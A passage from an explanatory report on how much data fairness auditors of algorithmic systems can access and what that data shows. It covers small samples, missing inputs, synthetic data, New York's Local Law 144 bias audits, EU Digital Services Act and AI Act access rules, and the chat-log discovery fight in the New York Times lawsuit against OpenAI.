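Sharing fewer records is the simplest way to expose fewer people. In the simulation, keeping only 30% of the records lowered the share of estimates within the baseline interval from 100% to 68% on average. Below about 1,000 records, the estimates varied so widely that the audit became unreliable.

Some audits found bias in the wrong direction. In the Georgia case with a true gap of seven percentage points against Black parolees, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 showed a gap against white parolees, as did 25% of samples of 500. These rates are surprisingly high, because the Georgia model predicted that about 70% of parolees would reoffend, and at that rate a simple random sample of 1,000 should reverse a seven-point gap only about 1% of the time. The published figures also include variation from retraining the model on different splits and from resampling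 each sample, which may explain some of the difference. Getting the direction wrong is still a real risk, but it may be less likely for an auditor with a single random sample of 1,000 than these figures suggest.

An auditor who must build a copy of the model needs more data, because some of the records are used to train the copy. The copy gave equally reliable results when the same number of records was left for the audit. But the researchers calculated that the auditor would need about 160% more records than the original audit set to get 90% of the Georgia estimates within the baseline interval.

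The total number of people matters less than the number in the smallest group. Zaccour and colleagues think an auditor needs at least several hundred people per group even when the data are otherwise perfect. Many audits have far fewer. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines audits of several models, including one of hospital readmissions among people with diabetes. For that model, the comparison of true positive rates by race used 43 readmissions from 38 patients in one group and 31 from 24 patients in the other. With so few cases, the standard error of the gap between the groups could be around 12 percentage points.

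The same paper tested whether a model's numerical settings, such as the precision of its arithmetic, could change an audit's verdict. The pass mark was a gap of 0.05. Six of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included 0.05 changed, and none of the other 43 did. When a result is close to the threshold, a technical choice unrelated to fairness can change whether a model passes.

Dividing the data differently can also change the result. In one small-group example from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a fixed threshold detected a violation in roughly half of the random splits, while the paper's proposed test, which accounts for group size, detected none. Such a test avoids false alarms, but it cannot make up for a lack of evidence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's outcomes would have to be, given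 its size, before an auditor could call them a disparity. For very small groups, no outcome is extreme enough. For example, if a tool rejects 70% of all applicants, it would reject all eight members of a group by chance about 5.8% of the time (0.7⁸), so even that result would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

Error rates in small groups also change in jumps. If only five people in a group did the job well, the tool's true positive rate for them can be 60% or 80% but nothing in between. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that such jumps affect many common measures of accuracy and can hide or exaggerate differences between groups.

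### Missing columns and uneven gaps

Data minimisation, a principle of European data protection law, means sharing only the personal data that a task requires. The law also requires the data to be adequate for the task. Organisations can limit what they share but neglect adequacy, because they may not know which columns an audit needs.

Removing columns does not harm a basic comparison if the records already include the model's predictions. It causes problems when the auditor runs the model, or a copy of it, on records that lack some of the inputs. Both models in the simulation had 18 inputs. The table gives the share of estimates within the baseline interval when the auditor could query the original model.

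| | 1 input removed | 6 inputs removed | 12 inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, small disparity | 93% | 92% | 54% |
| Georgia, large disparity | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |
| New York, small disparity | 61% | 5% | under 1% |
| New York, large disparity | 51% | under 1% | under 1% |

An estimate can fall outside the interval without being misleading. Zaccour and colleagues judged that the Georgia results became unreliable only after five to seven of the least important inputs were removed, and the New York results after two or three. But a single missing input could mislead the auditor if the model depended on it heavily. Where the true disparity was large, the estimates moved towards zero, so an auditor was likely to understate it or miss it. Auditors often have no list of the model's inputs, so they cannot tell that any are missing.

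Gaps in the data cause different errors when they affect one group more than another, as often happens with disadvantaged groups. The researchers deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records and had the auditor query the model. On average, 72% of estimates fell within the baseline interval when 1% of values were missing, 37% when 5% were missing, and 6% when 20% were missing. The gaps made a model that treated the groups alike look biased, and they made a large disparity look slightly smaller.

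In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, Zaccour and colleagues argue that people should take an audit seriously when it finds a worrying disparity in imperfect data, since incomplete data is more likely to hide disparities. This is good advice when columns are missing, but it is less safe when the sample is small or one group has more missing values, because in both of those cases the simulated auditors could find a disparity that did not exist. The researchers tested each problem separately, and they expect that a dataset with several at once would probably be useless for an audit.

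### Disparities that vanish from synthetic data

A synthetic data generator learns statistical patterns from real records and uses them to produce artificial ones. An auditor can then study individual rows without, in theory, seeing anyone's real information. The artificial records are useful for an audit only if the generator has learned how race relates to the model's inputs and to the outcome.

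Zaccour and colleagues used each of four generators to produce 100 synthetic samples for both datasets. Data from PrivBayes, which has differential privacy built in, made the models look fair whether the true disparity was small or large. The other three generators preserved some of the difference between the two cases but still understated the disparity. When the true disparity was large, no generator's estimates overlapped with the baseline, so an auditor relying on the synthetic data could have cleared a severely biased model.

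A possible reason is that a dataset with 18 columns has too many combinations of values for a generator to learn them all. Many generators therefore keep only the relationships that seem strongest, which may not include a link between race and the outcome. The researchers also created the large disparities themselves, by changing people's recorded race, so a real disparity might be easier or harder for a generator to reproduce.

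Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They propose that auditors generate synthetic data as soon as they receive the real records, then delete the originals so that hackers cannot steal them. They tested this on census, COMPAS and diabetes records, with a privacy budget of 1. In every experiment, the fairness measures from real and synthetic data differed by less than 0.1 on average, which they regard as good agreement.

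The detailed results are much less reassuring. A disparity of 0.1 means ten percentage points, which is large, and many of the real disparities were smaller than that. An average error below 0.1 is therefore little evidence that the method preserves the large ones. The table shows the gap between women and men in the share that three models predicted would earn over $50,000, using the census records.

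| Model | Gap in real data | Gap in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.172 | 0.005 |

The two large gaps almost disappeared. In the COMPAS data, some gaps shrank and others grew, including the gap in false positive rates, which rose from 0.025 to 0.080. These figures support Zaccour and colleagues' warning better than they support the paper's own conclusion. Yuan and Wang do report more accurate results when the auditor sets the generator to preserve the link between the protected group and the true outcome. That may help when the auditor knows in advance which disparity to look for.

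Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, use synthetic data to fill in facts an organisation never collected. A bank might have customers' occupations, savings and loan outcomes but not their race, while a census has occupation and race. Their method combines the two datasets through the column they share, occupation. In tests on three standard datasets, fairness measures from the combined data were close to those from real data. In census records, the method also preserved the link between race and income much better than CTGAN, one of the generators that Zaccour and colleagues had tested. On a scale where 0 means a perfect match, their method scored 0.002 and CTGAN 0.132.

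But on the same measure, a baseline that assumed no relationship between any of the columns scored 0.005. If a method that ignores race can do almost as well, a good score is weak evidence that the data would reveal racial bias. The result for sex is more convincing, at 0.001 against 0.026 for the baseline. However, the shared column in that test recorded family relationships such as husband and wife, which often reveal a person's sex.

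The method also depends on an assumption that could hide discrimination. The simplest version of this assumption is that race is unrelated to savings among people with the same occupation. Suppose Black teachers have less savings than white teachers and the bank's model favours people with savings. The model would approve fewer Black teachers, but the synthetic data would give both groups the same savings, so the disparity would not appear.

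Andrey and colleagues looked at which groups synthetic data represents badly, using nearly 490,000 American Community Survey records from five states. The records covered about ten times as many white people as Black people. They measured how far relationships between pairs of columns in the synthetic data departed from those in the real data, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a generator called AIM and a privacy budget of 1, the average error was 2.9 for white men, 3.0 for white women, 8.6 for Black men and 8.8 for Black women. Every generator they tested was less accurate for Black people than for white people.

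A version of AIM without any noise still had errors of 12.0 for Black men and 3.2 for white men, so privacy noise was not the main cause of the gap. The generator had fewer examples from the smaller group, and a single model for everyone tended to fit the majority. Training a separate model for each group helped a lot when privacy was weak. At a budget of 10, the error for Black men fell from 8.2 to 4.4. At a budget of 1, it fell only from 8.6 to 8.1, because the noise had more effect on models trained on small groups. Andrey and colleagues measured data quality and did not run audits, but their results suggest that synthetic data is least reliable for the groups that auditors often most need to study.

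### Public totals and controlled access to records

Zaccour and colleagues recommend combining two forms of access. Organisations would publish differentially private totals for each group by default, along with the sample size and privacy budget, so that anyone could check for basic disparities. Independent auditors would also get controlled access to real, complete records, for example through a secure environment where they can analyse the data remotely without copying it.

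Their evidence for the first part is strong as long as the groups are large. An audit of small groups needs weaker privacy protection or more people. The pymetrics audit, for example, examined positions with as few as 30 applicants of known race. In a group of 30, noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of more than nine percentage points, enough to hide many of the disparities the audit was meant to detect. People who applied to several positions would make the problem worse, because each would affect several counts and the organisation would have to add more noise.

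Even accurate totals cannot show why a disparity exists. Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, needed individual patients' records to trace the hospital score's bias to its cause. An auditor who has only noisy totals also uses more of the privacy budget to test each new idea. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes scores for how far a private dataset departs from chosen standards of fairness. Such scores could show an auditor where to look, but finding the cause would take further analysis.

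The second part of the recommendation follows from these limits, but Zaccour and colleagues did not test it. Controlled access still requires someone to hold the real records and decide who may use them, so it reduces the risk of a leak without removing it. It is also harder to obtain than published totals, which an organisation can release once, because an auditor's access depends on the organisation's continued cooperation or on a legal duty.

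LinkedIn has a working system, built by Osoba and colleagues, for comparing a product's results across racial groups without letting anyone see individual results by race. It uses a member's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six racial or ethnic groups. It also uses the answers of the 6% of members who reported their race, after randomly changing about 5% of those answers. This step provides weak protection on its own. Its ε of 4.5 means that a recorded answer can be up to 90 times as likely for one true answer as for another. The system therefore relies mainly on encryption. One team holds the race estimates and another holds the results of the product under test. They combine the two in encrypted form, decrypt only the totals for each group, and delete the combined records.

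Osoba and colleagues used the system to test two of LinkedIn's ranking models and found no statistically significant disparities. To get enough data for one of the tests, they had to merge the six groups into two, which could hide differences between the groups they merged. They also reported a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals did not overlap, which is a lenient criterion because there can be a real difference even when the intervals overlap. In the other test, the model scored below 80% of its overall average for every racial group, which suggests that the people tested were unlike LinkedIn's users as a whole. The team thinks the most likely cause is that it had to leave out members outside the United States and in certain states with strict privacy laws, but the totals do not show whether that is right.

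## What New York and European law let auditors see and test

An evaluator who wants access to real records needs either a company willing to provide it or a law that requires the company to do so. Three laws, one in New York City and two in the European Union, create such duties. New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited for bias every year. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms. The EU's AI Act lets public authorities inspect the data behind some AI systems and test others themselves.

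### The audit that New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates for jobs or promotions with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Auditors count as independent if they had no part in developing, selling or using the tool, and have no job with the employer or vendor and no significant financial interest in either. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

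The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule compares this ratio with 0.8, but the New York law sets no minimum and requires no particular action when the ratio is low. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

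The city's rules include an example with 2,571 applicants. The tool selects 48% of the men and 47% of the women, a ratio of 0.98. The lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 appears only when sex and race are combined. The tool selects 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41%) and 52% of the white men, a ratio of 0.79.

Those 17 women make up less than 2% of the sample, and the rules let an auditor leave such small groups out of the impact ratios. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, and the auditor's reason for leaving it out. There is a good statistical case for this exemption, because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But it also means the main results may not show how the smallest groups fared.

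Many tools produce a score, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, then compares the shares. This can miss a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

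The law does not require any outcome data, so an audit can meet all its requirements without calculating a single error rate.

### Which data the auditor may use

The rules distinguish "historical data", which employers collect while using the tool on real candidates, from "test data", which is any other data. Auditors must use historical data unless there is too little of it for a "statistically significant" audit. For example, an employer with plenty of data from three years of use may not rely on an audit of test data. The city has not defined statistical significance for this purpose, and it sets no requirements for test data. It asks only that the published summary explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from.

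An audit may combine historical data from several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Combining data gives the auditor larger groups, but it can hide a disparity in a particular job, as the overall totals did at pymetrics.

The city also bars auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, though this ban is in the agency's answers to frequently asked questions, not in the rules. It excludes methods like LinkedIn's surname-based estimates of race. Auditors can use only the information that applicants choose to give. They must leave everyone else out of the calculation, reporting only how many people they left out.

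### How missing information changes the impact ratio

Applicants who leave a demographic question blank can change an audit's result a great deal. Suppose a tool assesses 450 applicants, 100 of whom did not give their sex.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded | 60 of 200 (30%) | 36 of 150 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Sex not recorded | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0.25 |
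| Everyone | 80 of 250 (32%) | 41 of 200 (20.5%) | 0.64 |

The auditor sees only the first row and the fact that 100 people are missing. The published ratio is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio is 0.64. The true ratio is lower because the tool selects men and women at much less equal rates in the missing group than among those who gave their sex. If it had selected 30% of the missing men and 24% of the missing women, the ratio would have stayed at 0.80. An auditor without the missing information cannot tell these two cases apart.

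In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how far missing information could move the ratios in real audits. For each group, they assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to it, then worked out the ratio if the tool had selected none of them and if it had selected all of them. They kept the comparison group's selection rate fixed. In the example above, women's selection rate could range from 36 of 250 (14.4%) to 136 of 250 (54.4%). Dividing by the men's 30% gives an impact ratio between 0.48 and 1.81.

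When the researchers applied this method to published audits that gave the number of missing people, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, 28% could have been below 0.8. Neither figure is an estimate of how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

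Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits also report how often the tool selected people whose race or sex is unknown. That would help, but perhaps not much. In the example, the tool selected 25 of the 100. If all 25 were men and the 75 it rejected were all women, the overall ratio would be 0.42. If the 25 were all women and the 75 all men, it would be 1.60. (The first figure is below the 0.48 in the earlier range because this calculation also lets the men's rate change.)

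The city's guidance might make the problem worse. It allows employers that do not collect demographic data to use test data if they lack enough historical data for an audit, so an employer that never asks about race or sex could end up with a less informative audit than one that does.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The published audits may therefore not be typical of the tools in use. The gap does not prove that employers are breaking the law, because not all such software falls under it and employers have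 wide latitude to decide whether theirs does.

About 75% of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, the researchers could not tell. Some of the test data could not have revealed anything about the tool. In one case, the auditor had used a random number generator to invent the applicants' scores, and random scores will on average favour no group, whatever the real tool does. A test with matched applications would be far more useful, but the rules count both as test data.

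In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. Comparing each of the 14 combined categories with the most selected one exaggerates small random differences, so the 53% figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. If each category has 30 people and a tool gives every person a 50% chance of being selected, chance alone would typically produce a selection rate of about 65% in the most selected category and about 35% in the least selected, a ratio of just over 0.5.

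Many audits also lacked basic information or contained results that should not have been possible:

- 83% had missing race or sex information for some applicants, and in several audits the missing applicants far outnumbered the rest.
- 54% reported an impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.
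- 62% did not identify the job.
- 86% did not give the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires.

The researchers also found audits from different employers that appeared to contain the same results for the same tools. The rules allow employers to share an audit, but readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

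Despite these problems, some auditors and vendors drew sweeping conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it had no demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor said a tool had failed.

Auditors struggled to get data. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The rules do not entitle auditors to any particular form of access. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify how an auditor accesses the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may receive a spreadsheet of results from the vendor and never run the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits usually omitted what access the auditor had, and they recommend that lawmakers consider letting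 auditors run their own tests under future laws.

### How New York enforces the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

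The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaints often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls were misrouted. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Nobody had fully investigated these possible violations, but the difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial.

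Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the 17 problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and publication. They write for DCI Consulting, which itself conducts audits under the law, including those where Gerchick and colleagues found repeated results. They say the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to create a process for finding violations without complaints, to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to commit to a full investigation of the problems the Comptroller found. The department cited limited resources and said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

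Better enforcement would not fix problems in the rules themselves, such as the lack of standards for test data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to its consumer protection rules for the year from July 2026, but none to the rules on bias audits. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

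### Requesting data under the Digital Services Act

New York requires employers to commission audits, while the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers choose what to investigate. Article 40 of the Act applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has formally designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request these companies' internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and to check whether the companies' countermeasures work. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, sets out the procedure for these requests.

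Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it. A newsroom like ProPublica would probably not qualify, because the law defines a research organisation as one whose main purpose is research or education.

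The researchers send their request to a regulator, not to the platform. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. It has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request or tell the researchers why it will not, but it can take longer if it explains the delay.

The regulation gives a long list of data that researchers might request:

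- what individual users saw and how they responded
- the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations
- information about how advertisers target people
- records of content moderation, including changes to the systems that do it
- results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users and compares what happens

Platforms must publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, but researchers may also ask for data it does not list. This matters because outsiders often do not know what a company records. Platforms must also supply explanatory material such as codebooks, which define each column in a dataset.

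A platform can ask the coordinator to change a request on only two grounds. The first is that it does not have access to the data, for example because the data does not exist or encryption prevents the platform from reading it. The second is that sharing the data would create a significant vulnerability for the security of its service or for confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether safeguards would prevent it. Commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can lead to stricter conditions for access.

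The coordinator sets those conditions. It can let researchers download the data, or require them to work in a secure environment with individual accounts and activity logs. It can also require a non-disclosure agreement. Platforms may not add their own conditions on how researchers handle personal data, and they may not use storage and deletion rules to obstruct the research. Of the three laws, this one addresses the conflict between privacy and auditing in the most detail. It gives researchers the real records and controls how they use them, instead of limiting them to noisy totals or synthetic data.

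The procedure can be slow. A decision on an application filed on the first day would not have been due until the second half of February 2026. If the platform then objected and lost, it could ask for mediation, at its own expense, within five working days. The parties would have up to 20 working days to start the mediation, which could last up to 40. The coordinator can refuse to take part, and any agreement needs its consent. With mediation, even one of the first applicants could have waited until the summer of 2026 for any data.

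### Why researchers cannot demand an experiment

Article 40 covers data that a platform already holds. It gives researchers no right to change the platform's settings, submit their own inputs or make the company run a new experiment. A platform asked for the results of an experiment it had never run could reply that the data does not exist, which is one of the two permitted objections.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a recommendation system leads teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. The platform's records can show what it recommended and what the teenagers watched, but not easily whether the system created the interest or responded to it. An experiment could separate the two by giving a random half of the teenagers a different version of the system. If the company has already run such a test, the researchers can ask for the results. Otherwise they must work with ordinary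 records, so the company decides which experimental evidence exists.

The same limits apply to chatbots, if Article 40 covers them at all. It covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service. When the Commission adopted the delegated regulation in July 2025, Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* listed 19 companies and services that the regulation covered. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and X, which all have chatbots, but no company whose main product was a chatbot. The regulation does not mention chatbots, but researchers might be able to request data about one that is part of a designated platform if they can link it to a systemic risk there.

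### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. As Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, one of the three violations was obstructing researchers' access to public information. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting it independently, including by "scraping" (using software to copy it from web pages), and its official application process created further obstacles. The other two violations concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

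The decision relied on a different part of Article 40, which entitles researchers to data that is already public on a platform. It therefore shows that the Commission will punish a company for obstructing research, but not how well the new procedure for internal data works. The fine covered all three violations, so it does not show how much was for obstructing researchers. X had 90 working days to submit a plan for improving researchers' access.

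### What the AI Act lets authorities inspect

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities, but not independent researchers, stronger powers over AI systems. Its strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Under Article 74, the national authorities that supervise these systems have a right to full access to the developer's documentation and its training, validation and testing data where they need this for their work. Developers may have to provide the access remotely, for example through a software interface.

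Article 21 lets the authority request a finished hiring tool's automatically generated logs, if the developer controls them, to see how the tool treats real applicants. Neither article mentions outcome data, so an authority might still be unable to calculate error rates.

Source code is a last resort. Under Article 74, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the requirements for high-risk systems.
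- It has exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the developer's data and documentation, or they have proved insufficient.

This order suits a bias audit, where running the tool usually reveals more than reading its code. Separately, Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, ask the supervising authority to organise a test of a high-risk system if the documentation does not show whether the law has been broken.

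Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind popular chatbots. The Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

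For these evaluations, the Commission can request access through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This lets it choose its own inputs and run experiments, which researchers cannot demand under the Digital Services Act. Unlike Article 74, Article 92 does not make source code a last resort, though it sets its own conditions for starting an evaluation. It does not name model weights, so a developer could dispute whether the quoted wording covers them. Evaluators would get the white-box access that Casper and colleagues consider necessary only if it does. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

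The powers in Article 92 have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act's original timetable set the same date for the requirements on high-risk hiring tools, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Until they apply, an authority that obtains a hiring tool's training data has no high-risk requirements to check it against.

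## ChatGPT users' conversations as evidence in the New York Times lawsuit

A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over data. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery, and a judge settles disputes about what they must produce. The New York Times has used discovery against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since suing it and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. Other publishers have since joined the lawsuit, including the New York Daily News, Ziff Davis and the Center for Investigative Reporting (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

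The publishers object to OpenAI training on their articles and to "regurgitation", meaning ChatGPT reproducing them for users. Exhibit J of the Times's complaint gave 100 examples of articles that ChatGPT had allegedly memorised, according to *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024). In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug". It suggested that the Times had "intentionally manipulated prompts" and "cherry-picked" its examples, Insurance Journal (2024) reported.

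A prompt can make copying more likely, for example by supplying the start of an article and asking the model to continue. If the model produces the rest, this proves that it can reproduce the article, but not that ordinary users receive such copies. How often users receive them matters because OpenAI's defence is "fair use", an exception to copyright that depends partly on harm to the market for the original. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) supports that defence and argues that the court should look at outputs "under realistic conditions". ChatGPT's logs contain the most direct evidence of those conditions.

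### Inspecting the training data in a locked room

The Times first asked for the training data, requesting documents in February 2024 that would show which of its articles OpenAI had used. OpenAI agreed to an inspection. In July 2026, the publishers filed a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI for misconduct during discovery (News Plaintiffs, 2026). According to the motion, OpenAI's lawyers told the court in September 2024 that the company had no tools to search the data efficiently. The court therefore ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled environment in which the publishers would do the searching. OpenAI had proposed a single room in San Francisco, with laptops it would provide.

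The publishers' lawyers and experts repeatedly traveled across the country to use it. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased all their programs and search results from one of the machines.

OpenAI disputes this account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It says the Times requested a change to the machine's set-up, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been storing its searches. OpenAI says no actual data was lost and the Times only had to run the searches again. Either way, the publishers had to repeat work because they depended on machines that OpenAI controlled.

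The two sides then spent three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run, and OpenAI produced results in June 2025. The publishers allege that it could have done so from the start, because it had already built tools to search the training data for their articles as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. Their main evidence is an OpenAI employee's testimony from April 2026, much of which the public version of the motion omits. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

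### The demand for chat logs

The publishers needed users' conversations to prove that ChatGPT had repeated their articles to users, because training data could prove only that OpenAI had copied them. OpenAI was deleting some of these conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete.

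The order covered chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that users own their conversations and that the publishers wanted the company to disregard users' decisions for "tactical leverage". OpenAI says it later restored users' control over their chats. The publishers allege that it never complied with the order, and at a hearing in February 2026 Wang said there was still an issue about "how and whether" it had.

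The two sides also disagreed about how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. By OpenAI's account, the Times demanded 1.4 billion in May 2025. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned that the logs often ran to more than 5,000 words and might include addresses or passwords.

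OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's outputs. It said the publishers had conceded this, but Wang disagreed that they had. News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext".

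If OpenAI's figure is right, fewer than 2,000 of the conversations were relevant, and almost all the users in the sample had nothing to do with the case. But under OpenAI's proposal, the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to find the relevant conversations. A search for a newspaper's name, for instance, would miss a copied passage that didn't mention the newspaper.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose calls the government had recorded, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that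 OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome form of discovery.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the redacted sample "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hid many of their names and web addresses, which made copies of their articles harder to find.

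Lighter redaction puts users at greater risk, because readers can sometimes identify people from what they wrote even when names are removed, as Wen and Li found with interview transcripts. OpenAI therefore also used access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that were not directly relevant.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers say that OpenAI had assembled one dataset of 78 million conversations by June 2023 and had already removed identifying details from it. In May 2026, after the publishers had spent months demanding this dataset, OpenAI told them that it had for over a year been on the computers used for the training-data inspection, which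 they hadn't known. A catalogue of available data, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act requires from platforms, might have prevented the dispute.

### How many copies a sample should contain

Suppose ChatGPT reproduces part of an article in one of every million conversations. The number of cases an evaluator should expect in a random sample is the sample size multiplied by the rate:

20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20

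The actual number will vary by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number, here about 4.5. Around 95% of such samples would contain between 12 and 29 cases. Smaller samples can easily contain none.

| Conversations in the sample | Expected cases | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 20 million | 20 | Almost zero |
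| 120 million | 120 | Almost zero |

A sample of 20 million is therefore large enough to give a fair estimate of the overall rate. It is less useful for tracking changes over time, which the Times also wanted to do. If the conversations were spread evenly over 23 months, a sample of 20 million would contain, on average, fewer than one case per month, and a sample of 120 million would contain about five.

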